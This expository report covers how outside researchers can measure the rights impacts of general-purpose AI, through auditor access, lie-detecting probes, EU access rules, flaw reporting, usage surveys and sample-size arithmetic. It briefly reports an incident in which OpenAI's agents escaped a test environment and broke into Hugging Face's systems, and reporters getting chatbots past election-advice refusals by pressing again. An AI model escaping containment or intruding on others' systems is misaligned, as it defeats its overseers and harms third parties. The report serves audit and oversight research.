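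The terms of a visit to an AI company can severely limit what outside researchers examine and report. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

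A team that spent two minutes on each conversation could read about 4,300 in the same 18 working days. If a harm occurred in 1 in 2,000 conversations, they would expect to find about two cases. They would need to use a classifier to pick out likely cases first, then check a sample of the conversations it discarded.

### When model internals help

Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied each probe's size, how much of the model it could see and how many queries it could make.

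In the fairness test, the probes examined 1,650 small classifiers and estimated the gap between each one's average predictions for two groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, using more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. Giving the probes access to the classifier's internal calculations reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. This access helped less because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

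Access to the model's internals mattered more when the developer cheated. In another test, the developer sometimes reported a classifier's answer to a different question from the one the auditor had asked. Probes based only on the final prediction did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. They improved with access to the raw score behind the prediction, and again with access to some of the internal layers.

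The researchers also trained probes to detect lies by four large language models. They measured success as the chance that a probe would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer; guessing would give 0.5. The probes averaged 0.90 when trained on 3,000 conversations without access to any internal layers, and reached 0.92 with access to one layer and only 100 conversations. Probes with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds.

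A team that tests for discrimination should therefore usually ask for more free queries before it asks for the weights. If it suspects that a developer gives evaluators special answers, it can also send some questions from ordinary accounts that the developer doesn't know about. Researchers still need to confirm the fairness result on chatbots, because the classifiers had only five inputs and produced a number rather than text. Goyal and colleagues also plotted the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, and a real auditor couldn't pick the best run in this way.

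### Why developers restrict access

Developers cite trade secrets and user privacy as reasons for limiting access, and they also have security reasons. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used API access alone to extract training data, bypass safeguards and train rival models on the answers. Stein and colleagues add that competitors could use figures on use by sector to find gaps in the market, and that other malicious users could learn from details of misuse.

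Developers have good reasons to guard weights and raw logs. Those reasons are much weaker when a researcher only wants to send a model 500 pairs of invented job applications, since any paying customer could learn the same things. Yet terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which can be read broadly enough to cover ordinary paired tests. The researcher then risks losing the account or being sued.

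### The Code of Practice's terms

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept some limits on how they treat outside evaluators. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, a signatory must do the following:

- give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its private reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards;
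- refrain from training on the evaluators' tests without their express permission;
- take no legal or technical retaliation against them for testing or for publishing their findings;
- delay or block publication for no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's published disclosure procedure. Thirty business days is about six weeks, so a warning that a model gives wrong voting deadlines might not appear until after the election.

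The duty to provide access has one main limit: it covers only systemic risks that the developer has identified. Researchers who study harmful manipulation can rely on it, because every signatory must assess that risk. Researchers who study name-based discrimination have no claim to free access under the measure if the developer has decided that such discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model. The duty also lapses if the developer can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

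The measure gives evaluators access to models but not to logs, so they can test how a model behaves but not measure how often real users encounter that behavior. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of "appropriate" access under the Code and suggests black-box access for minor updates or models with low systemic risk. That may be suitable for evaluating dangerous capabilities, but a minor update to a widely used chatbot can change how it treats millions of people, so for rights, the number of users is as good a reason for scrutiny as a jump in capability.

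### Legal protection and flaw reports

Researchers have asked for protection that does not depend on a developer's list of risks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed wording for two promises that AI companies could make. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, offer an appeal if it did, and never limit research just because the results might hurt the company.

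A group of 34 authors took the argument further in *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Two of them summarise it in a post, Longpre and Appel (2025), *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The group argues that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or report them to only one developer although other companies' models have the same flaws. They want companies to offer safe harbours, pay for reports of flaws beyond security, and accept anonymous reports. They also propose a central body that would send each report to every company affected and, after a delay, to the public.

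The standard report form would suit rights research because it covers how often a bad answer appears as well as how to reproduce it. A single pair of job applications proves little, so a useful report on discrimination has to include the whole set of pairs and the statistics.

Part of this system now exists. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can report a flaw in a general-purpose system. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and produces one report for many recipients. When the site opened in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Dai and colleagues point out that flaw disclosure alone does not involve looking for patterns across reports, so it does not replace the aggregated reporting they propose.

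Legal protection for outside researchers still depends largely on whether companies choose to offer it. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for finding security flaws, has drawn up a safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt, according to CyberScoop. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supports requiring developers to offer one. A requirement would help most with companies that have the most to hide, since they are the least likely to offer protection voluntarily.

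### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers enforceable rights to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. It covers public and non-public data separately. Qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can ask the company directly for public data, such as posts and view counts.

Researchers who want non-public data apply to a national regulator. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work, disclose their funding, can protect the data and will publish their results free of charge. If they qualify, the regulator sends the company a formal request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

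To get access, researchers must study systemic risks or the company's measures against them. The Act lists harm to the rights to privacy, expression and non-discrimination among those risks. A company therefore cannot block a study of discrimination by leaving discrimination off its own list of risks, although it can under the Code of Practice.

Early enforcement of Article 40 concerned public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome for researchers. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access, two years after opening the case. The detailed rules for non-public data took effect only in October 2025. A right to data can take years to enforce, and by then a developer may have replaced the model researchers wanted to study.

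On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brought it under these rules. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, so as of early December 2026 researchers cannot yet count on Article 40 to get ChatGPT's data.

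ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but people also use the chatbot for other things. If a recruiter pastes in CVs and asks for a ranking without a web search, that conversation may fall outside the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to be settled only as the Commission supervises the company. Even where the law applies, a regulator would have to decide whether researchers need the text of private conversations or only counts.

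### Chats and images that researchers can collect themselves

Outside researchers can get some usage data without the developer's permission. Stein and colleagues mention WildChat, whose creators offered people free use of OpenAI's models in return for consent to publish their conversations. It contains about a million conversations, and anyone can check an analysis against the text. But people who accept such an offer differ from ordinary customers, and the service lacked some of ChatGPT's features.

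Users can also donate their own logs. Several chatbots let people download their history, and EU data protection law entitles them to a copy of their personal data. Donated logs can show how someone's conversations develop over months, and researchers can ask the donors what happened next. A donor's friends and colleagues appear in the chats without having agreed to be included, so the donor should be able to remove names and whole conversations before sending anything.

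When researchers use donated conversations to estimate how often a harm occurs, the number of donors matters more than the number of conversations. Suppose 1,000 people donate 300 conversations each, and researchers find a harm in 150 of the 300,000, or 1 in 2,000. If the cases come from 150 people, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 2,400. If they come from 15 people with ten cases each, the range widens to about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 3,600. Neither range accounts for how people who volunteer may differ from those who do not.

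### Estimating Grok's sexualised images

When a model's output is public, researchers can sample it directly. At the end of 2025, X added a feature for editing pictures with Grok, xAI's chatbot, and users began asking it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

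CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X, so each sampled image represented about 230. It classified the sample with the help of an AI tool and found that about 65% were sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million sexualised images.

With a sample this large, the sampling error is only about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is less precise because it rests on about 100 images in the sample, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classifier errors have little effect on the main estimate. If the classifier caught 95% of the sexualised images and wrongly flagged as many as 20% of the others, the corrected total would still be about 2.8 million. But images of children made up only 0.5% of the sample, so wrongly flagging 0.5% of other images could account for almost every case. People therefore need to check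 these images individually, though the law in many countries restricts who may do so.

The definition of a sexualised image makes a much bigger difference. CCDH included realistic images of people in underwear or swimwear. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images posted over nine days, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. The gap between CCDH's 65% and the Times's 41% is far too large to be due to chance, and much of it probably comes from what each team counted.

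Neither total is a count of victims. CCDH did not examine the requests behind the images, so its estimate may include images of invented people and of people who had consented. One woman may also appear in many images. The sample would contain about 250 pairs of images of the same person if the 3 million images showed 300,000 real people ten times each, and none if they showed 3 million people once each. Researchers could use the number of pairs to estimate the number of people, but they would have to match the victims' faces, which would further intrude on their privacy. The sample also leaves out images that users made privately in the Grok app.

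Researchers can be sued even when their work needs no permission. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in 2023 over its research into hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, but a smaller group might not have been able to afford the defence.

### A dispute over voting answers

On 2 November 2026, the day before the US midterm elections, the broadcaster NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots' answers to voters' questions. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained mistakes that might cause someone to register too late or turn up on the wrong day. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot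 one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar. The same argument arose in 2024, when testers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that half of the answers they had obtained through developer interfaces were inaccurate. Llama 2's answers included a nonexistent service for voting by text message in California. Meta responded that Llama 2 was "a model for developers", not something the public would ask about elections.

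The objection is reasonable, because a chatbot can answer differently from the model behind it. But other companies build products on the API, and their customers may get answers without Anthropic's safeguards. The API result is a fair test of the model those companies start with, but a poor basis for ranking the chatbots that most voters use.

"Comparable" is too vague to settle the dispute. If IFPG had sent 50 questions through each route and a third of the answers were wrong both times, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend 18 percentage points in either direction, so the website could still be much more accurate. To settle it, testers could send the same several hundred questions through both routes on the same day and have people grade the answers without knowing which route each came from. They should also publish the questions and answers, because Anthropic recently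 changed the default instructions that Claude follows on its website when users ask for voting advice, and nobody can repeat the October test on the old version.

In NPR's own test of five chatbots, reporters posed as three New York voters and asked for recommendations. All five chatbots refused at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again, all but Gemini gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates. OpenAI objected that a test designed to elicit a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic cited its figure of 0.01% of US conversations.

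The test results and the objections can both be right. The reporters showed that a voter could easily get around the refusals, but they didn't measure how many voters did. Anthropic's figure, which suggests that few people ask Claude for such advice, doesn't cover how Claude answered them. An outside team with a sample of the relevant logs could count how often people asked for such advice and how often they got it.

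### What developers disclose about use and impact

The number of voters who received misleading answers remains unknown for a similar reason. To estimate it, an outsider would multiply each chatbot's error rate by the number of voting questions it received. Anthropic published the share of conversations about elections, but outsiders can't convert that share into a number unless the company also reveals how many conversations there were in total.

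Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, the average fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Developers disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, how people used their main models, and what effects that use had.

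The researchers had added companies and changed the indicators, so part of the fall in scores may reflect a harder test. A high score also shows only that a company publishes information, not that its model respects people's rights. Still, companies' secrecy about how their models are used makes rights impacts especially hard to measure, because outsiders can measure error rates with their own tests but can rarely find out how many people are exposed to the errors.

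## Surveying users and people affected by others' use

Developers' records and outside tests both leave out people who never open a chatbot. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. In it, 51% of all adults and 77% of those aged 65 and over said they never used chatbots. These people can still lose a job interview or a benefit because somebody else used a model, and a survey can reach them whichever company supplied the model.

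### People who stay away or stop

Many people who don't use chatbots still read models' output. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% were unsure whether they had read any. Since 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read these summaries but don't use chatbots.

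A developer can see that someone has stopped using an account, but not why. Pew offered non-users five possible reasons for not using chatbots, and 79% cited concern about how companies would use their personal information. None of the five was a bad experience, so the answers would not distinguish a man who gave up chatbots after one revealed his illness to a colleague from someone who had never tried one.

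Pew also changed its question. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave it up would have counted as a user in 2024 but probably not in 2026.

Surveying the same people repeatedly makes it easier to find those who stopped using AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of a US panel, and 1,241 people took part in both. The share who had not used or interacted with AI in the past month rose from 16% in February and March to 21% in June and July. Researchers could ask those who stopped why they did. Both figures are far below Pew's 51%, probably in large part because Annenberg asked about any AI, not just chatbots.

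### Worry, experience and outcomes

Surveys about AI measure three different things, which people often confuse.

| What the survey measures | Example of a question | What the answers show |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | Will AI make your personal information less secure? | How many people expect harm |
| Reported experience | Since 1 June, has a chatbot revealed something private about you? | How many people believe it happened to them |
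| Measured outcome | How many days did the letter give you to appeal? | How many people received a wrong deadline, once someone checks the answers against the law |

Most polls in the news measure worry, which is weak evidence of impact. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% of non-users and 69% of heavy users expected AI to harm privacy and data security over the next ten years. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that half of Americans were worried about AI in August 2026, as were 48% of daily users. If worry came mainly from harm people had suffered while using AI, daily users should be more worried than others. People who worry less may use AI more, which could hide some of that difference, but a worry poll cannot separate the two effects.

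Worry can also rise without any change in how models treat people. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so part of the rise may come from people making up their minds.

The answers a survey offers also affect its results. In 2026, Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Another 9% said it does more good, so at most 39% could have said it does more harm. The difference from Quinnipiac's 55% may be due more to that middle option than to public opinion.

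Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of US adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. This forecast does not measure how many people's information has leaked. When Pew asked about effects people had noticed in their own lives, 5% of adults (about a tenth of chatbot users) said chatbots made them less informed, while 28% said chatbots helped.

Worry is still worth measuring when it changes what people do. About 40% of US adults avoid chatbots at least partly because of concern about their data (51% × 79%, from Pew's figures). Avoiding a product could become the loss of a right if people have no other safe way to find information, but it is not one in itself.

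### What the nearest surveys asked about experience

Two large surveys asked about harm that people had already met, although neither asked the questions an investigator of rights most needs.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents from October and November 2024. Researchers asked about four online harms that "may have been AI-generated": false information, financial fraud, deepfakes, and content promoting violence, abuse or hate. Of the respondents, 67% had encountered some form of harm a few times, and 39% many times. False information was the most common, at 61%. For each harm, at least 20% of respondents were unsure whether AI was responsible. Nearly all (94%) were concerned about the spread of such content.

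When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 65% of the survey's respondents chose procedures for appealing against its decisions. This shows demand for due process, but not how many people have been denied it. The survey had no questions about whether people had lost privacy, been treated worse than others or been unable to get an explanation for a decision.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) comes closer to the rights in question. The researchers surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. They asked people "How concerned are you about these potential negative outcomes" and whether they had personally experienced or observed each one.

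| Negative outcome | Moderately or highly concerned | Had experienced or observed it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy or intellectual property | 82% | 41% |
| Human rights being undermined | 79% | 34% |
| Bias or unfair treatment | 68% | 31% |

The right-hand column is a poor estimate of how many people suffered harm. "Observed" may include reading about a case, so one well-publicised incident could produce millions of yes answers. The first row counts a leaked diagnosis and a copied photograph together. The researchers randomly assigned each person to questions about generative AI, healthcare AI, recruitment AI or AI in general, so the combined figures are not rates for general-purpose models.

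*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 43% had experienced or witnessed "many of these negative outcomes". This headline figure is the average of the percentages for the survey's 13 outcomes, so it does not show how many people had experienced or witnessed several of them. The share who had experienced or witnessed at least one must be at least 55%, because that many reported a loss of human contact.

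### Mistaken attribution

People often cannot tell whether AI caused what happened to them. In the Melbourne study, 90% of people used social media, but 47% of all respondents did not know that it relies on AI. Only 18% of people in the UK survey had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not ask about direct experience of such systems because it thought people would find it hard to say whether they had encountered them.

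People also make the opposite mistake, blaming AI for a fraud that a person committed by hand. Others may then repeat the figures without mentioning this uncertainty. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release about the survey, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, reports that 67% had encountered "some form of AI-related harm", but omits that the harm may not have involved AI.

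### Two ways to ask about an unfair decision

An investigator can avoid much of this problem by asking people what happened and finding out separately whether a model was involved. Compare two wordings:

- "Has AI ever treated you unfairly?"
- "Since 1 June 2026, has a public office refused, reduced or stopped a benefit you claimed? If so, which office was it, did its letter give a specific reason, and how many days did you have to appeal?"

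When a survey asks whether AI has treated people unfairly, a woman whose refusal letter came from a chatbot may answer no because nobody told her a chatbot was involved. Another respondent may answer yes because of a film recommendation in 2019. Respondents also have to decide what counts as AI and as unfair, so two people with the same experience may give different answers.

Both neighbours can answer the second question from their letters. Their answers also supply a denominator, the people whose benefits an office refused, reduced or stopped. The investigator can then find out which offices used a model and compare their letters with those from other offices. Offices that adopt a model may already differ from the rest, so it is better to compare how both kinds of office changed from before the model's introduction to after it. The investigator should ask last whether anyone mentioned a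 computer program, so that the subject of AI does not influence the earlier answers, and should include "don't know" as an option.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) contains definitions that an investigator can adapt. It defines one harm as the loss of "welfare benefits, pensions, housing, etc" through the malfunction, use or misuse of technology. People can report the loss, but the investigator usually has to establish what role technology played.

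A fixed period helps limit memory errors. People forget minor events and may think a memorable one was more recent than it was, which would inflate a count for the past six months. The interviewer can start the period at a date people remember, such as a holiday or the previous interview, and ask them to fetch the letter. A fixed period also allows comparison over time, whereas the share of people who have "ever" experienced a harm tends to grow even if the harm becomes rarer.

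### Questions that people were afraid to ask

A survey may be the only way to count questions that people wanted to ask a chatbot but did not, because an unasked question leaves no log. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), a survey study of 14 privacy harms, notes that surveillance alone can inhibit free expression, even if nobody collects or uses the data. An investigator could ask, "In the past three months, was there anything you wanted to look up or ask a chatbot but did not, because someone might find out?" The investigator could then ask whom the person feared and whether they found the information elsewhere.

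Such withdrawal can also make a harmed group look safer than it is. Men in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey were more likely than women to report online harms that may have involved AI. The Institute suggests that women may encounter fewer of these harms because they limit what they post. If so, their lower reporting rate partly reflects a loss of expression. Surveys about harm should therefore also cover what people do to avoid it.

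Some people will not answer sensitive questions honestly. A migrant, for example, may not want to tell an interviewer that she avoided asking an AI model about her visa. In a technique called randomised response, she tosses a coin that nobody else can see. She says yes regardless of the truth if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so the interviewer cannot tell why she said yes.

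Let *p* be the share of people for whom the true answer is yes, and *y* the share who say yes. Half of all people say yes because of the coin, and the other half answer truthfully, so

*y* = 1/2 + *p*/2, and therefore *p* = 2*y* − 1.

If 53% say yes, the estimate is 6%. The extra privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if everyone answered a direct question honestly. The investigator would need almost 18 times as many people to get the same precision as the direct question. The method makes sense when many people would otherwise lie, because a larger sample cannot correct false answers.

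### Including small and vulnerable groups

A sample that represents the whole country may include too few people from a small group to support conclusions about that group. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds. It then weighted the answers so that each one from an over-represented group had less influence on the national results. If a group makes up 4% of the population but 12% of the sample, each of its answers counts for a third as much as it would without weighting.

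The attempt only partly succeeded. The researchers wanted at least 380 people from each minority ethnic group. They considered nine survey companies, but even the panel they chose had only 353 Black members. They invited all 353, and 198 took part. An estimate near 50% from 198 people has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points before allowing for weighting, compared with 5 points for 380 people. Broad ethnic categories also hide differences, such as those between people of Bangladeshi and Chinese origin.

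The method of contact also affects who a survey reaches. The researchers interviewed 222 people by telephone, 65% of whom had low digital skills. An online survey would have missed many of them. The researchers still expect that people with few digital skills are under-represented.

A list of one deployer's decisions is usually more useful than a national panel for finding the people it affected. If an agency refused benefits to 1 in 200 adults in a year, a survey the size of the Institute's would include only about 18 of them. The agency could instead draw a random sample from its list of refusals and post the invitations itself, so that researchers learn only the names of people who reply. Researchers have to find people who appear on no list, such as those an official discouraged from applying, through advice centres or community groups. These people's answers can help identify a problem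 but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

Paid online surveys may also attract automated replies. *What's Privacy Good for?* included a survey question that people could not see but a program reading the page could. An answer to it reveals a program, although a program that works from an image of the screen might not see it either.

### Repeating the survey

To measure change over time, researchers should keep a survey's wording and population the same. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's surveys, the share of people concerned about AI in welfare assessments rose from 44% to 59% in about two years. The Institute treats this comparison as only indicative because the first survey covered Great Britain, the second covered the whole United Kingdom, and the mix of people differed.

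Surveying the same people again gives a more precise estimate of change than surveying new people. In Annenberg's panel, opposition to new local data centres rose by 11.8 points between the two surveys, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 16.6. When the researchers compared the two answers of each person who took part in both surveys, the interval ran from 9.0 to 16.1. They would have needed almost twice as many respondents to narrow the first interval that much by surveying new people.

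Panel members drop out, and those who suffer harm, for example by losing their home, may be among the hardest to contact again. Repeated questions can also make people notice things they would otherwise have missed. Adding some new members to each survey round lets researchers check for both problems.

### What interviews and consultation add

In the earlier example of a benefits office, appeals may fall because confidently worded letters from a model discourage people with good cases, which would be a harm. They may also fall because the letters explain the law so well that people with weak cases decide not to appeal, which would be an improvement. When a survey shows only that appeals fell, interviews can help identify the reason.

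Fairly few interviews are enough to discover an experience, though they cannot establish how common it is. If 10% of affected people had an experience, the probability that 30 randomly chosen interviewees would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The interviewer still has to ask questions open enough for that person to mention it.

In a community consultation, affected people help decide what to measure. A disability organisation might point out that a refusal by telephone harms a deaf claimant even if the reason is correct, and researchers could then add a question about accessible formats. Consultation works best before the questionnaire is final. Organisations may not speak for all their members, so researchers should also talk to people outside them.

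In Measure 3.1 of the EU's Code of Practice, Samwald and colleagues list surveys, lay interviews and community consultations as optional ways to study effects on people, "including vulnerable groups". The measure concerns information that is not specific to one model, so general research on chatbots could satisfy it. Practical guidance is also scarce. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners have repeatedly called for more help with field studies, which examine systems where people use them.

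### Linking answers to usage records

Usage records seldom show what happened after a chat, such as whether someone regretted sending a message the model drafted. If users agree, researchers can ask them a month later and compare their answers with the records.

Survey answers can be linked to chat records without showing either the researchers or the developer all the data. A participant could agree to share only the number of refusals, the subjects and the model versions. The developer would send this information under a code number, and the researchers would match it to survey answers that the developer never receives. Participants should be able to refuse the link and still take the survey, and to withdraw later. The records can correct some errors of memory, such as a wrong date for a refusal, but not errors about events outside the chat.

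Users who let researchers link their survey answers to their accounts may differ from those who refuse. Suppose 800 of 2,000 users allow the link, and 5% of them report a privacy loss, compared with 9% of the other 1,200. The rate among all 2,000 is 7.4%, so an analysis of the linked group alone would understate it. Researchers can see this difference because both groups answered the survey. Affected third parties are harder to include because they have no account to link. If they consent, a deployer could match their answers to its decision records.

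### When a developer pays for the survey

A developer that pays for a survey can choose the questions, the respondents and the results it publishes. If it recruits through its own app, it will miss everyone who has stopped using it. Kaye (2026), in *Taking no seriously*, describes a survey of 100 US non-users by the AI developer Inflection AI, and concludes that they have little trust in AI or the companies that build it. A sponsor can evidently publish an unflattering result, but readers cannot know what an AI company has left unpublished. A sample of 100 also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

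The best safeguard is to give an independent organisation control of the sample and the right to publish, and to agree on the questions before anyone sees the answers. The Ada Lovelace Institute published its questions, data and analysis code, so others can check whether another interpretation fits the answers better. A developer could do the same after removing details that might identify anyone, and could also publish the questions it decided not to ask.

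## Detecting small harms spread across many people

A survey can count harms that people notice, but it may miss a diffuse harm even if every respondent answers honestly. Logs, tests and reports may miss it too. Developers and researchers can still measure some of these harms, but they need data on far more people than usual and a credible comparison group.

### Four obstacles to ordinary monitoring

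The most obvious obstacle is that the effect is small. In the earlier example, a model cuts the chance of an interview from 10% to 9% for applicants with certain names. An employer with 500 such applicants would interview about 45 of them instead of 50, a difference that often arises by chance. Detecting the effect requires data on many more applicants.

Surveying more people doesn't help if they cannot notice the harm, as these applicants cannot. The investigator has to measure the outcome directly, here using records of who got an interview.

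Other causes can produce the same outcomes as an AI model. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user who becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. A larger sample would measure the link between use and isolation more precisely, but it wouldn't show which came first.

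A comparison with unaffected people would help, but there may be hardly any unaffected people left. Over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*). Sharma and colleagues had a similar difficulty with Claude. The rise in harmful potential described earlier came mainly after May 2025, around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Comparison with similar users who had stayed on the old models would have helped to show whether the new models caused the rise.

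Even if everyone encounters AI, researchers can compare people who encounter it more with people who encounter it less. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses where students could easily hand their work to a chatbot with courses where they could not, before and after ChatGPT's release. This design has two weaknesses. Models, students' habits and grading rules kept changing after the release, and any effect equal in both kinds of course would cancel out.

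### How many people a study needs

Suppose 1.0% of people suffer some harm without a model and 1.1% suffer it with the model. To find out how many people a study needs to detect the difference, a researcher first chooses two error rates. The usual choices are a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect, and 80% statistical power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, each group needs

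*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. For 1.0% and 1.1%, *n* is about 163,000. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people.

| Rate without the model | Rate with the model | People needed in each group | Extra people harmed among 100 million users |
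|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 | 500,000 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 1.05% | 640,000 | 50,000 |

Most outside researchers work with far smaller samples. When the rate is 1%, a survey of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.44 percentage points, more than four times the difference between 1.0% and 1.1%. A study with 2,000 people in each group would detect that difference only about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would find a difference if there were none. It would also exaggerate any harm it found, because a gap must reach about 0.63 points to be statistically significant, and the true gap is 0.1 points.

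Small harms are easier to detect in hiring because interviews are common. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% in the share of applicants who get interviews takes about 13,500 applicants in each group. An employer with 500 in each group would have only an 8% chance of detecting it, but 30 such employers could probably detect it by pooling their records.

### What zero cases can rule out

A developer may check a random sample of conversations, find no harm and report that the model is safe. But if the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cases in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

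(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the same limit as for false alarms earlier.

If reviewers find no cases in 10,000 conversations, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. If the sample contains one conversation from each of 10,000 users, up to 30,000 of 100 million users could have had a harmful conversation. Ruling out a rate above 1 in a million would take 3 million conversations with no cases found. If reviewers miss half of the cases they read, the upper limit on the rate doubles.

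### Comparing model versions at random

A developer can rule out most other causes by randomly assigning users to the old or new version of a model. The two groups should then differ only in the version they use and in chance variation, which the confidence interval accounts for.

Large developers have enough users to detect small harms in an experiment that compares two versions of a model. Sharma and colleagues flagged severe reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations. To detect a 10% relative increase in that rate, a developer would need about 2.2 million conversations with each version. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day has enough for both versions in about an hour. The developer would need more if the same users appear repeatedly, and the classifier that flags conversations would have to make errors at the same rate for both versions. The experiment would also miss any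 effect that takes months to develop.

A randomized experiment can miss a small harm when many people don't use the feature they are offered. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, which gave randomly chosen customer service agents access to an AI assistant. The estimated effect of using the assistant was about four times the effect of having access to it, because many agents with access did not use it. If a quarter of people use a new feature, a harm of 0.1 points among users averages 0.025 points among everyone offered it. A study would then need about 2.5 million people in each group to detect the harm.

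The Alibaba experiment also shows why the choice of outcome matters. The assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 32.3% and improved subjective service quality, but it had almost no effect on how often customers came back within three days. Similarly, a benefits office that measured only claimants' satisfaction could wrongly conclude that its decisions had become fairer when only its letters had become friendlier.

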